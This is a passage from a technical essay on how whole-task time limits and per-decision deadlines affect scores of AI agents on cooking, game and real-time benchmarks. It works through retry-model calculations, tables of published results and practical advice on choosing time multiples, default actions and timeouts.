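Sun and colleagues argue that a very tight limit fails systems that only need a little more time, while a very loose one wastes computing resources and might "artificially inflate the success rate". Most models struggled above level 4 and often used all the time they had. They therefore preferred 1.5 to 2, and estimated that it saved about 33% of the computing resources.

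### Checking the reasons

If every run reaches the limit, stopping at 1.5 T\* instead of 2 T\* saves 25% (0.5/2), not 33%. The 33% figure is the increase from raising the limit from 1.5 T\* to 2 T\* (0.5/1.5).

Even 25% is an upper bound, since a run that succeeds within 1.5 T\* takes the same time under both limits. The lower limit therefore saves the most on tasks that the agent mostly fails. At level 1, GPT-4o failed only 6% of its runs, so at most 6% could have used the extra time, and the lower limit saves less than 3%. At level 6, it failed 96% of its runs, and the saving could reach 24.5%.

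GPT-4o also did worse at level 4 than the explanation suggests, succeeding in 17 of 50 runs (34%). It averaged 70.5% over the first four levels, so "most tasks" is true of the four levels together but not of level 4.

Chance variation is also large. With 50 runs per score, two scores of around 34% have to differ by almost 19 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A comparison of this size could easily miss a real gain from a longer limit.

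The argument about inflated scores depends on what the score is meant to measure. Counting a dish delivered after 1.9 T\* overstates how efficiently the agents work, but not how often they can complete the task, because the dish is still correct.

Sun and colleagues tested the time limits on only two of the ten models. They left out OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 70% at level 1 and 2% at level 2. Its low score at level 2 may mean that it could not solve the tasks or only that it was too slow.

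If the agents do not adapt to the time limit, a single set of runs at γ = 2 would have been enough for the whole comparison, because the scores at lower multiples can be calculated from the completion times. In the prompts they print, Sun and colleagues tell the cooks to finish in the shortest time but give no limit.

The human results offer some support for a multiple of 1.5. Ten volunteers worked in five pairs, and each pair attempted two randomly chosen tasks per level. They had near-perfect results at all six levels. If they had the same limit as the models, 1.5 times the optimal time is enough for two players who must talk to each other.

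The limit also affects partial credit. Collab-Overcooked scores each cook's actions against a reference sequence with the formula

(1 + β²) × D / (m + β² × n),

where m is the number of actions in the reference, n is the number the cook took, D is how many reference actions the cook completed in order, and β is 0.95. The benchmark then averages the two cooks' scores.

Suppose Bob completes the first five of his nine actions for the pumpkin soup and then keeps acting to no effect. With T\* = 19, he can take 28 actions at γ = 1.5 and 38 at γ = 2. His score is 0.28 under the first limit and 0.22 under the second, although he makes the same progress in both cases. So a longer limit can raise a model's success rate while lowering the partial credit for its failed runs.

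### A retry model

A simple model shows why a small change in γ can matter so much. Suppose a task requires n successful steps. Each attempt at a step takes one unit of time and succeeds with probability q. A failed attempt changes nothing, so the agent can try again. The optimal completion time is n, and the limit allows γn attempts, rounded down.

The agent finishes in time exactly when at least n of those γn attempts succeed. If attempts are independent, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the success rate is

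S = P(Binomial(γn, q) ≥ n).

With γ = 1.5, an agent whose attempts succeed 60% of the time has 15 attempts at a 10-step task. It needs 10 successes but gets 9 on average, and it completes the task in about 40% of runs. On a 40-step task, it has 60 attempts and needs 40 successes but gets 36 on average, and it completes the task in only 18% of runs.

With γ = 2, the agent has 20 attempts at the short task, averages 12 successes, and completes the task in 87% of runs. On the long task it has 80 attempts, averages 48 successes, and completes the task in 97% of runs. The long task is harder than the short one at γ = 1.5 but easier at γ = 2, although each attempt is equally likely to succeed in all four cases.

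| Chance that an attempt succeeds (q) | 10 steps, γ = 1.5 | 40 steps, γ = 1.5 | 10 steps, γ = 2 | 40 steps, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 1% | 59% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 18% | 87% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 72% | 76% | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.8 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The reversal comes from a threshold. A step takes 1/q attempts on average, so the average completion ratio is 1/q. The agent usually finishes in time if γ is greater than 1/q, which means q must be greater than 1/γ. This threshold for q is 0.67 at γ = 1.5, 0.5 at γ = 2 and 0.33 at γ = 3. An agent with q = 0.6 is below the threshold at γ = 1.5 and above it at γ = 2.

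The threshold becomes sharper as tasks get longer, because good and bad luck even out over many steps. The standard deviation of the completion ratio, which measures how much it varies between runs, is

√((1 − q)/n) / q.

For q = 0.6, the average completion time is 1.67 times the optimal time, with a standard deviation of 0.33 for a 10-step task and 0.17 for a 40-step task. A limit of 1.5 times the optimal time is half a standard deviation below the average for the 10-step task and one standard deviation below it for the 40-step task. A limit of 2 times the optimal time is one standard deviation above the average for the 10-step task and two above it for the 40-step task.

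The choice of γ therefore determines which agents a benchmark can be used to distinguish. On 40-step tasks, agents with q = 0.6 and q = 0.7 are 58 points apart at γ = 1.5 but only about 3 points apart at γ = 2. Agents with q = 0.5 and q = 0.6 are 43 points apart at γ = 2.

The model also weakens the inference from Llama's results, because a success rate that barely changes between γ = 1.5 and γ = 2 may still rise at higher γ. An agent with q = 0.4 would complete a 40-step task in almost no runs at γ = 1.5, about 4% at γ = 2 and about 94% at γ = 3. An evaluator who tested only the first two limits might wrongly conclude that more time does not help.

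An agent that is equally reliable at every step can still appear to collapse on long tasks if q is below 1/γ. Sun and colleagues found a steep fall above level 3, but they have separate evidence that time limits don't fully explain it. They gave four models prompts from different points in level 3 tasks and scored only the next collaborative action. The models did well on the first such action and worse on later ones. These single answers had no time limit, so the actions themselves must have become less reliable.

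### What the model leaves out

That result contradicts the assumption that q stays constant. The model also assumes that an agent can always try again, so every agent with q above zero would eventually succeed. But in Collab-Overcooked, delivering the wrong dish removes it from the kitchen and often ruins the task. In the success curve, the model assumes p = 1 and describes only F(γ), the effect of speed.

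If an agent also needs an extra step to undo each failed attempt, the average completion ratio becomes 1 + 2(1 − q)/q. For q = 0.6 this is 2.33 instead of 1.67, and a limit of twice the optimum is no longer enough for most runs.

Other mistakes add no time. An agent that makes a mistake while the oven is running may not delay the task, because the dish has to finish cooking anyway. Collab-Overcooked also checks whether each action is valid and prompts the model to correct invalid ones, so an invalid action may not use up a timestep.

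The biggest omission is that real attempts are not independent. An agent that has misunderstood a rule may repeat the same error until time runs out, so extra time helps it much less than it helps an agent that makes random mistakes.

### What the Robotouille runs show

Robotouille has two single-agent sets of cooking tasks, one synchronous and one asynchronous, each with ten tasks in ten versions. In the synchronous set, every action takes effect at once. In the asynchronous set, food takes time to cook, and a good planner does something else meanwhile. Under the limit of 1.5 times the optimum, the best agent that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested, GPT-4o with ReAct, succeeded on 47% of the synchronous tasks and 11% of the asynchronous ones. With ReAct, the model writes down its reasoning, takes one action and sees the result before continuing.

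Most of the agent's successes were well within the limit. On the synchronous tasks, 26 of the 47 successes were optimal. On the asynchronous tasks, 1 of the 11 was optimal and another 7 took at most 1.25 times the optimum. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute the extra steps to inefficient actions such as waiting while food cooked. The agent succeeded in 16% of runs when it prioritized subtasks that could proceed on their own, and in 6% when it did not.

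The retry model does not easily fit these numbers. About a quarter of all synchronous runs were flawless. On a 24-step task, about the median length in this set, an agent with constant q would need q ≈ 0.95 to be flawless that often. Such an agent would almost always finish within 36 steps, yet GPT-4o finished within the limit in fewer than half of its runs.

Part of the gap arises because some tasks were much harder than others, but the failed runs show that many agents were stuck rather than slow. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that 45% of failed runs on the synchronous tasks ended further from the goal than they had started, and another 42% still had more than half of the optimal route left.

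These distances cap how much a slightly longer time limit could have helped. A run stopped at 1.5 T\* with more than half of the optimal route left would need more than 2 T\* in total, even if it made no further mistakes. Only 13% of the synchronous failures, or 7 runs, had half or less of the route left. At γ = 2, the same agent could therefore have scored at most 54% instead of 47%. On the asynchronous tasks, about 14 failed runs were close enough, so the score could have risen from 11% to at most about 25%. The real gains would probably have been smaller, because the agents would likely have made more mistakes.

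### The same benchmark with three times the optimum

Later work on Robotouille uses a looser limit. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (Li, Yan and Mortazavi, 2026) allows three times the listed optimal length, following an earlier paper on a planning method called ReCAP. Its agent, GiG, stores the kitchen and its own past states as graphs, receives a warning when it gets stuck in a loop, and sees the immediate result of each possible action before choosing one.

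With Qwen3-235B, GiG succeeded on 93% of the synchronous tasks and ReAct on 74%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, both scored 92%. The limit was twice as long as the one under which GPT-4o scored 47%, so the difference between these figures and GPT-4o's does not measure progress in models.

Li and colleagues also used different models and prompts. Their version of ReAct took the growing history of the run as input at each step, while Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had kept only the reasoning and action from the previous step.

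The optimal length used to set the limit also differed. The original limit was based on the optimal length for each version of a task. In the later results, the limit appears to be three times a single listed length per task, since all ten failed runs on a 68-step task ended at exactly 204 steps. The listed length is longer than optimal for some versions, since ReAct averaged 8.9 steps on a task listed at 10. For those versions, the limit is more than three times the optimal length.

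The two longest synchronous tasks show how much the limit affects the comparison between GiG and ReAct. Li and colleagues report the average number of steps over all ten runs of each task. The table gives the averages for Qwen3-235B's successful runs alone, calculated from the reported averages by assuming that every failed run used all the steps it was allowed.

| Listed length | Limit at 1.5 times | Limit at 3 times | GiG: successes and their average length | ReAct: successes and their average length |
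|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 steps | 94.5 | 189 | 10 of 10, 106 steps | 4 of 10, about 57 steps |
| 57 steps | 85.5 | 171 | 8 of 10, about 94 steps | 2 of 10, about 56 steps |

On the 63-step task, GiG's successful runs took more steps on average than a limit of 1.5 times the listed length would allow. At least two of its ten runs must have exceeded that limit, because no run could take more than 189 steps. ReAct's few successes took about as many steps as the listed optimum, so they would probably all still have counted under the 1.5 limit.

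GiG's lead on this task, 100% to 40%, would therefore have been smaller under the shorter limit. Li and colleagues attribute the extra steps to the effort of completing tasks that the other agents fail, which is consistent with these numbers. An agent needs time to recover from its mistakes, and a limit of 1.5 times the optimal time counts some of those recoveries as failures.

To compare the old and new results properly, an evaluator would need the step count of every successful run and the optimal length of every version. The evaluator could then rescore the newer runs with a limit of 1.5 times the optimal length, provided the agents did not know their limit. The two sets of results would still differ in models and prompts, but no longer in the limit.

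### When a larger allowance helps

*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how larger allowances affected recent coding agents. The agents had to design a circuit that runs a small language model and reproduces a reference exactly. Tests required the circuit to stay correct for 1, 4, 8 or 16 decoding steps, each processing one token. Four agents, built on Sol 5.6, Astra 6, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, started from the same partly suitable design.

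Each attempt had limits on wall-clock time, tool calls and output tokens. The experimenters multiplied all three limits by 0.5, 1 or 1.5. These are multiples of a baseline allowance rather than of the shortest possible time, so 1.5 here is not comparable with 1.5 in Collab-Overcooked. Each percentage in the table comes from 288 attempts.

| Decoding steps required | Accepted with the baseline allowance | Accepted with 1.5 times the baseline | Change |
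|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 85.8% | −1.7 points |
| 4 | 64.6% | 74.3% | +9.7 points |
| 8 | 56.3% | 68.8% | +12.5 points |
| 16 | 39.9% | 58.7% | +18.8 points |

The larger allowance made no clear difference on the easiest version, where the 1.7-point drop is well within chance variation. The gain grew with the number of steps required and reached almost 19 points at 16 steps. With half the baseline allowance, most attempts ended at a limit, and in each test condition at most 1 in 96 attempts succeeded at 16 steps.

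Because all three limits changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from time. In the benchmark's main design tasks, 489 of 1,888 attempts reached a limit before the agent submitted anything: 322 ran out of wall-clock time, 105 out of tool calls and 62 out of output tokens. One full round of tests and synthesis on a mid-sized reference design takes 162 minutes, so an agent with 12 hours can complete at most four rounds. For tasks like these, it can be useful to think of the time limit as the number of chances the agent has to test and repair its design.

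More time had no such benefit in an experiment in *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They studied agents that control a simulated household robot, for example to pack objects into containers of limited size. Their method compares several actions before choosing one and updates the model during the task, which makes each step take about three times as long. To rule out that their method did better only because it used more time, they gave an agent without these features three times as many steps.

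The plain agent's average success rate fell from 8.79% to 8.46% with the longer time limit, so its original limit was already long enough for what it could do. The new method reached 33.65%. In tasks that involved fitting objects into tight spaces, the plain agent scored zero under both limits. Hong and colleagues observed that it kept revisiting the same places and repeating failed placements.

The agents in AIChipBench could run tests, find where a design was wrong and repair it, whereas the plain household agent kept repeating its errors. An evaluator cannot infer from one benchmark how much extra time will help on another, and a sample of long runs on the new benchmark is a much better guide.

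### Choosing γ for a purpose

A multiple between 1.25 and 1.5 is reasonable for testing whether agents plan efficiently, provided that the optimum is reliable and the agent does not have to search for information. On short tasks, adding a few steps to the limit prevents a single slip from deciding the result. Even for this purpose, a looser limit with recorded completion ratios gives more information, because the evaluator can still count the runs that finished within 1.5 T\* and can also see whether the others took 1.6 T\* or 2.9 T\*.

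A limit meant to test whether an agent can do a task at all should be long enough for the success curve to level off. Three times the optimum is a sensible starting point for simulated kitchens, given how many steps GiG needed, but it may be far too short elsewhere. Some evaluations on Terminal-Bench have used up to 32 times the usual budget.

An evaluator can choose the multiple by running a pilot experiment on a few tasks of each length, with a very generous limit, and comparing the completion times of successful runs with the optimal time. If the slowest successes take 2.2 times the optimal time and the remaining runs continue far beyond that without succeeding, a multiple of 2.5 or 3 would cut off few successful runs. If runs are still succeeding near the end of the pilot's limit, that limit is too short. The pilot should include slow agents that recover well, because a limit based only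 on fast agents will disadvantage slow ones.

The retry model gives a rough estimate of the limit needed for each task length. Suppose the evaluator wants an agent with q = 0.6 to finish in time in at least 95% of runs. A 10-step task needs a limit of 23 steps, or γ = 2.3, while a 40-step task needs 78 steps, or γ = 1.95. Using the same multiple for both is more lenient for the long task. If mistakes take extra steps to undo, both limits need to be higher.

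An evaluation meant to predict whether an agent will meet a real deadline should use that deadline as the time limit. The multiple of the optimal time then varies with the length of the task, as it does under any flat limit.

To compare a new agent with published results, an evaluator has to use the same multiple and the same method of calculating the optimum, even if both seem poorly chosen. The runs can still continue to a larger multiple. For example, an evaluator who runs an agent on Robotouille up to 3 T\* can compare its score at 1.5 T\* with the original results and its score at 3 T\* with the later ones, as long as the agent has no information about when the harness will stop it.

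If the budget is limited, fewer runs with a longer time limit are often better than more runs with a shorter one. Halving the number of runs increases the margin of error by about 40%, and the evaluator can calculate that margin. A limit that is too short lowers the scores of slow agents by an unknown amount, and more runs do not reduce that error.

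## Setting a deadline for each decision

An agent that has only a whole-task limit can spend ten minutes on one decision and make up the time later. A per-step deadline removes that freedom, because the environment moves on whether or not the agent has decided. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* uses a simple form of the procedure, which repeats four steps until the game ends:

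1. The environment gives the agent an observation, such as the positions of the snake, the walls and the food.
2. The agent thinks, for at most the time allowed per timestep.
3. If the agent has produced a valid action by then, the environment executes it. Otherwise it executes the default action.
4. The environment advances by one timestep and produces a new observation.

In an environment that pauses while the agent thinks, the second step has no time limit and the third needs no default action. Because of the pause, every action applies to the situation the agent saw.

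Agents trained in an environment where thinking takes no time can learn to think for too long. *Engagement Process* (2026) describes a small learning program that chose among five modes of thinking, of which the slower ones were more accurate. After training in which thinking took no time, it chose the slowest mode in over 93% of episodes. When thinking did take time, it missed the deadline in 79% of episodes. A program trained with thinking time counted chose the slowest mode 21% of the time and missed no deadlines.

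### How old an action is when it takes effect

A response can arrive before the environment acts on it, so *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures two intervals. Response latency is the time from the observation to the response, and action age is the time from the observation to when the action takes effect.

Suppose the environment updates every d seconds, the agent observes it just after an update, and a late action takes effect at the next update. The action age A is then the latency L rounded up to a whole number of updates:

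A = d × ⌈L/d⌉.

In one of their Snake games, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. A model was given a position in which turning left was safe, but its response took 824 milliseconds and missed the next move. The snake went down instead and turned left one move later, into a fatal obstacle. By the formula, the action was 1,334 milliseconds old when it took effect. A latency of 700 milliseconds would have produced the same age, whereas one of 650 would have halved it.

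Shortening the interval between updates can hurt an agent even if its actions are no older when they take effect. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a multiplayer shooting game that updates every 250 or every 40 milliseconds. At each update, the game executes the agent's latest action if one has arrived since the last update. Otherwise the character does nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a median latency of 3.2 seconds, so it typically acted on one update in 13 at the slower rate and one in 81 at the faster rate. Its actions were about 3.2 seconds old in both cases, but each lasted only one update, so the character stood still for more of the game at the faster rate.

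In the cooperative version of the game, Gemini scored 0.78 when the game waited for it to respond, 0.13 when the game updated every 250 milliseconds, and 0.04 when it updated every 40 milliseconds. A simple rule-based program that responds almost instantly scored 0.33 or 0.34 under all three conditions, so the faster updates did not make the game harder for a player that could keep up.

### Time pressure in three games

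The Real-Time Reasoning Gym separates the effect of the deadline from the difficulty of the game. The agent crosses lanes of traffic in Freeway, eats food that soon disappears in Snake, and cooks with a scripted partner in Overcooked. The gym's token clock sets the deadline. Each setting had 32 runs, four on each of eight versions of the game. Scores range from 0 to 1.

The designers compared three kinds of agent built on DeepSeek models. The reactive agent uses a model without extended reasoning and chooses one action per timestep. The planning agent reasons for as long as it needs, even over several timesteps, and then carries out a sequence of actions. AgileThinker runs a planning model and a reactive model at the same time. The planning model reasons continuously, and near the end of each timestep the reactive model reads the unfinished reasoning and the current state, then picks an action.

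As the allowance fell from 32,000 tokens per timestep to 4,000, the planning agent's average score dropped from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive agent scored 0.39 throughout because its responses were limited to 4,000 tokens and so always fit within the allowance. The table shows the planning agent's scores by game at medium difficulty.

| Tokens per timestep | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
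|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 16,000 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 8,000 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The planning agent's average was still 0.77 with a deadline of 16,000 tokens but dropped abruptly to 0.11 at 8,000. An evaluator who tested only one deadline could have judged the agent either good or nearly useless.

The planning agent's score dropped first in Snake. At 16,000 tokens, it had lost more than half its score there and nothing in Overcooked. The default actions may explain the difference. A cook who stands idle loses a little time, while a snake that keeps going straight may hit a wall and die. In one game, the agent did not account for the snake's movement while it was planning, and the outdated plan steered the snake into a wall. The games also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

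The reactive agent did worse on harder games, but time pressure did not affect it. With the allowance fixed at 8,000 tokens, its average score fell from 0.89 on the easy versions to 0.15 on the hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. The planning agent, already short of time at this setting, also did worse as games got harder, and its score in Freeway fell from 0.34 to 0.10. The reactive agent acted on time but didn't look far enough ahead. For example, it went for the nearest food and trapped itself a few moves later. A tight deadline on easy games would therefore favor the reactive agent, and a loose deadline on hard games would favor the planning agent.

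### The same games with the clock stopped

RealtimeBench (Pan et al., October 2026) has 180 tasks in six types of game. The same tasks can run with the game paused during each response, at normal live speed, or at 1.5 or 2 times that speed. While a response is pending, the previous control stays active, so a running character keeps running. Scores measure progress from 0 to 100, averaged over ten test tasks per game.

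The researchers compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that averaged 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of choices and took 0.52 seconds.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live | Median latency: GPT-6.1-sol / Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.20 | 6.20 | 29.31 | 21.78 | 25.1 s / 1.02 s |
| Snake | 42.71 | 0.12 | 39.65 | 14.98 | 14.0 s / 0.33 s |
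| Tetris | 57.08 | 0.00 | 26.65 | 17.73 | 31.1 s / 0.26 s |
| Temple (avoiding obstacles) | 43.91 | 0.63 | 25.70 | 10.86 | 10.1 s / 0.43 s |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.00 | 0.10 | 41.59 | 8.63 | 9.3 s / 0.35 s |
| Bird (flying between pipes) | 33.20 | 2.00 | 6.93 | 7.07 | 5.5 s / 0.37 s |

With the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in all six except River. With the games running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 and Jev 13.51. Jev's average also fell by more than half, from 28.3 when paused, although it usually answered within half a second. Bird was the only game in which Jev did no worse when the game was running. In Bird, the model chooses a whole schedule of wing flaps, which the game carries out while the next response is pending. Pan and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result.

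Speed alone was not enough either. Another model, mini-Jev, answered slightly faster than Jev but averaged only 4.01. The best of the 13 models, StartLux 27B, took 0.82 seconds, longer than Jev, and averaged 16.62.

Some of the lowest live scores probably reflect the default action alone. In Snake, a score of 100 means eating 85 pieces of food, so GPT-6.1-sol's 0.12 means it ate one piece in ten games. Several much weaker models had the same score, and GPT-6.1-sol's did not change when the game ran faster. A snake that only keeps going straight may well score the same.

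### From late decisions to timeouts

A short calculation shows how many late decisions an agent can afford before it runs into the whole-task limit. Suppose a task needs T\* timesteps, the limit is γ × T\*, and each late decision leaves the agent standing still for one timestep. Let r be the on-time share, the fraction of decisions that arrive before their deadline. Before the limit, the agent makes r × γ × T\* useful moves on average. It needs T\* of them, so r must be at least about

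1/γ.

At γ = 1.5, two thirds of the decisions have to be on time. An agent whose on-time rate is exactly at this threshold finishes only slightly more than half of its runs, so it needs a higher rate to finish reliably.

The retry model also applies to late decisions, which waste timesteps just as failed attempts do. When an agent has both problems, its share of useful timesteps is the on-time rate multiplied by the success rate. If 80% of decisions are on time and 80% of those succeed, only 64% of timesteps are useful, which is below the two thirds needed at γ = 1.5. On a 40-step task, such an agent finishes fewer than 40% of its runs, compared with over 99% if it had only one of the two problems.

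Waiting that is part of the task lowers the required on-time share. The pumpkin soup takes 19 timesteps, including 6 that the cooks spend waiting for the oven and the pot. At γ = 1.5 they have 28 whole timesteps, which leaves 22 for the 13 actions on the longest chain. They therefore need an on-time share of about 13/22, or 59%, instead of 67%.

The calculation also assumes that the environment discards a late decision and the agent starts over at the next timestep. If the environment instead applies the decision late, whether the agent finishes in time depends on how many timesteps it needs per decision. An agent that always needs two timesteps to decide acts only every second timestep, so it cannot finish in time at γ = 1.5 unless it can choose several actions at once.

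### When waiting does harm

The 1/γ rule fails if the default action does more than waste a timestep. Suppose each late decision undoes c steps of progress, as when a robot on a slope rolls backwards. The average progress per timestep is then r − c(1 − r), and this must be at least 1/γ. Solving for r gives

r ≥ (1/γ + c) / (1 + c).

| Effect of a late decision | Share needed at γ = 1.5 | At γ = 2 | At γ = 3 |
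|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stands still (c = 0) | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| One step undone (c = 1) | 83% | 75% | 67% |
| Two steps undone (c = 2) | 89% | 83% | 78% |

A longer limit helps much less in the lower rows. If the default action can end the run, a longer limit may not help at all. Suppose a late decision is fatal with probability h and otherwise only costs time. Over a task of n steps, even an agent with unlimited time survives to the end with probability

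(r / (r + (1 − r)h))ⁿ.

The fraction is the chance that the agent makes its next useful move before a fatal delay. With r = 2/3, h = 10% and n = 20, the agent finishes 38% of its runs. If every late decision is fatal, an agent that makes 95% of its decisions on time finishes only 36%.

Jev's results in Snake fit this pattern. About 95% of its responses took no more than 0.44 seconds, the time between the snake's moves at 1.5 times the normal speed. Only about one response in twenty should have been late at that speed, yet Jev's score fell from 14.98 to 2.47. Other delays may have contributed, since an observation may not come right after a move.

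Freeway limits both the length of a run and the time for each decision. A run ends after 100 timesteps, and the medium roads can be crossed in 13 to 16, so the limit is between 6 and 8 times the optimal completion time. When a decision is late, the default action keeps the agent moving in the same direction, possibly into traffic, and a collision sends it back to the start. If late decisions only wasted time, the agent could cross even the longest of these roads by making about 16% of its decisions on time.

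Wang and colleagues compared their shooting game with two environments in which delays do little damage. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in each, once with the environment waiting for the model and once with it updating every 40 milliseconds. With the timed updates, the model's success rate stayed at 55% on cooking tasks and fell from 45% to 40% on building tasks, but it fell from 70% to 5% in the shooting game. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, but the difference between the shooting game and the other two environments is too large to be chance.

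Whether waiting is harmless also depends on what the evaluator measures. In *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), eight models guided a simulated robot through crowded streets. The robot reached its destination in 91.3% of runs when the world paused during decisions and in 94.1% when it kept moving. But collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per run, and 84% of those in the moving world happened while the robot stood still, waiting for a decision. The share of runs that reached the destination without any safety violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%. The instructions encouraged shorter moves only in the moving world, but that difference cannot easily explain collisions with a stationary robot.

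### Choosing the deadline

A designer can take the deadline from the situation the test represents. In ROAR, 250 milliseconds approximates a human's simple reaction time, and 40 milliseconds is a common update interval for robots. Such deadlines support conclusions about those situations, but they may do little to distinguish between models if all of them are far too slow. The three models ROAR tested through an API had median latencies of 1.5 to 3.2 seconds, so neither deadline gave them time to answer.

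Alternatively, an evaluator can choose deadlines based on the agents' response times. The gym's 8,000-token limit is enough for a model without extended reasoning but often too small for one with it, so it is useful for comparing the two. Since the planning agent went from good to nearly useless between two neighboring settings, an evaluator should test at least one deadline that most decisions meet and one that many miss.

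A paused run of the same tasks is worth doing because it shows what the agent could do without time pressure. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, tested models on 50 web tasks and games. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% when the clock was paused during inference, but 14% and 24%, respectively, when it kept running. Without the paused result, a reader might conclude that Claude could not do most of the tasks.

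Human performance is a less reliable guide to a fair deadline. In the same benchmark, people completed 72% of the games but only 7.3% of the web tasks, where they needed time to read unfamiliar rules. GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2% of the web tasks under the same time pressure.

### Choosing the default action

The default action should be whatever the real system would do without a new instruction. A cook would stand idle, and a vehicle would usually continue on its course. Making the default safer than reality, for instance by stopping a car instantly, would hide the main drawback of slow decisions.

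The evaluator should also run the environment with no agent, so only the default action executes. This takes almost no compute and shows what an agent would score if it missed every deadline. In competitive games this score can be well above zero. ROAR gives credit for survival, and even random actions scored about 0.1 in its competitive version.

### Late answers and unfinished requests

The environment can discard a response that misses its deadline or execute it later. Discarding makes sense if the opportunity is gone, as with an expired link. It also keeps the on-time share easy to interpret, since every timestep has either a timely decision or a default action. In a useful refinement, *Late but Valuable* (2026) kept late answers without executing them, to compare each one with the fallback action that replaced it.

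Executing late answers is closer to how most software behaves, since it still processes a click that arrives two seconds late. Tang and colleagues let the environment advance by the length of the delay and then apply the action, which may no longer fit the situation. RealtimeBench reduces this risk in Tetris by checking whether the chosen placement is still reachable when the response arrives. If it is not, the agent can get a second request. Such a check is reasonable if a real product would include it, but the evaluator should then describe it as part of the harness.

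The harness must also either cut off a request at the deadline or let it finish. Cutting it off gives the agent a fresh observation at every timestep, but may leave it with nothing to execute. In the gym, DeepSeek's reasoning model usually produced no action when cut off after 4,000 tokens, and it scored 0.01 on average, against 0.39 for the model without extended reasoning. Cutting off requests is therefore fair only to agents that can give a usable answer at short notice.

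Letting requests finish preserves the reasoning but can leave the agent unaware of the environment for a long time. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested models on 36 tasks in the online battle game League of Legends, which keeps running while the models generate their responses. Each task has a time limit of 5 to 20 minutes and a limit of 100 responses. The harness checks the time before each request and action, but does not interrupt either once it has started.

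In one run, a request took 144.6 seconds. The model had seen its character fighting monsters, but by the time it answered, the character had died and reappeared at its base, and an inactivity warning covered part of the screen. The click meant for the fight landed inside the warning. A per-request timeout of, say, 20 seconds would have discarded that answer but given the agent a chance to look again.

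LOLPlay's two limits also affect different models. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash with low reasoning effort reached the limit of 100 responses in 26 of the 36 tasks and the time limit in only one. GPT-6 Astra with high effort ran out of time in 23. On an 8-minute task, the response limit ends a run early if each round of observing, thinking and acting takes less than 4.8 seconds. The cap therefore removes part of a fast agent's advantage, and an evaluator who wants to measure that advantage should set the cap high enough that agents don't reach it before time runs out.

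If the harness does not interrupt requests, the last one can also run past the whole-task limit. Yu's harness executes no actions after the limit, but the game keeps running, and some of the benchmark's checks read the state at the end of the run. On an 8-minute task, a final request of 144 seconds could add up to 30% more game time, during which a character may gain gold or lose health. Recording the state when the limit expires avoids this problem. LOLPlay does this for some tasks, such as having at least half of a character's mana left after eight minutes.

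## Measuring what late answers cost

Suppose an agent makes 80% of its decisions on time, and 80% of its decisions are good. The share that are both can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It is 80% if the late decisions are also the bad ones, because the deadline then removes no good decisions, and 60% if every late decision is a good one. Multiplying the two rates gives 64%, which is correct only if lateness and quality are independent.

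Late decisions may well be better than on-time ones, because a model that thinks longer about hard cases will be late most often on the cases where thinking helps most. *Late but Valuable* measures this effect on simulated laboratory decisions, for which the researchers could calculate the exact value of every answer.

### An accept-or-reject decision

In the simulation, a model reads one, three or five noisy measurements of a sample of optical fiber or quantum dots (semiconductor nanoparticles), then accepts or rejects the sample. Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns nothing. Removing the sample deducts the same tiny amount in every case. If the answer is late, the laboratory rejects the sample by default.

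The value of an answer is its expected gain over this default. If the measurements indicate a 90% chance that the sample is good, accepting it gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Rejecting it gains 0, even if the answer is on time, because the laboratory would have rejected the sample anyway. The model can therefore add value only by accepting samples.

The main experiments use Claude Haiku 5.5 in two modes. In fast mode it answers directly, and in thinking mode it chooses how much to reason first, often not reasoning at all. Thinking mode earned 0.123 points more per decision than fast mode with a 60-second deadline, but only 0.005 more with a 2.1-second deadline. The model generated new answers for each deadline, so this comparison cannot show whether the lead shrank because good answers arrived too late or because the model answered differently.

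### Why the product of averages goes wrong

An evaluator might predict the value an agent delivers by multiplying its on-time share by the average value of its answers. The error in this prediction has an exact formula. Let

- π be the share of answers that are valid, meaning well-formed and naming an available action,
- T be 1 for a valid answer that arrives on time and 0 for one that arrives late,
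- v be the gain of a valid answer over the default action, and
- t be the average of T, which is the on-time share among valid answers.

Write E for an average over valid answers. The prediction is π × E[T] × E[v]. The environment executes only the answers that are on time, so the delivered value is π × E[Tv]. The prediction is too high by

π × (E[T] × E[v] − E[Tv]) = −π × Cov(T, v).

Cov(T, v) is the covariance of T and v, which is negative when on-time answers tend to be worth less than late ones. To put the error in more familiar quantities, split the average gain into its two parts:

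E[v] = t × (mean gain of on-time answers) + (1 − t) × (mean gain of late answers).

Since E[Tv] is t times the mean gain of on-time answers, substituting both expressions gives

error = π × t × (1 − t) × (mean gain of late answers − mean gain of on-time answers).

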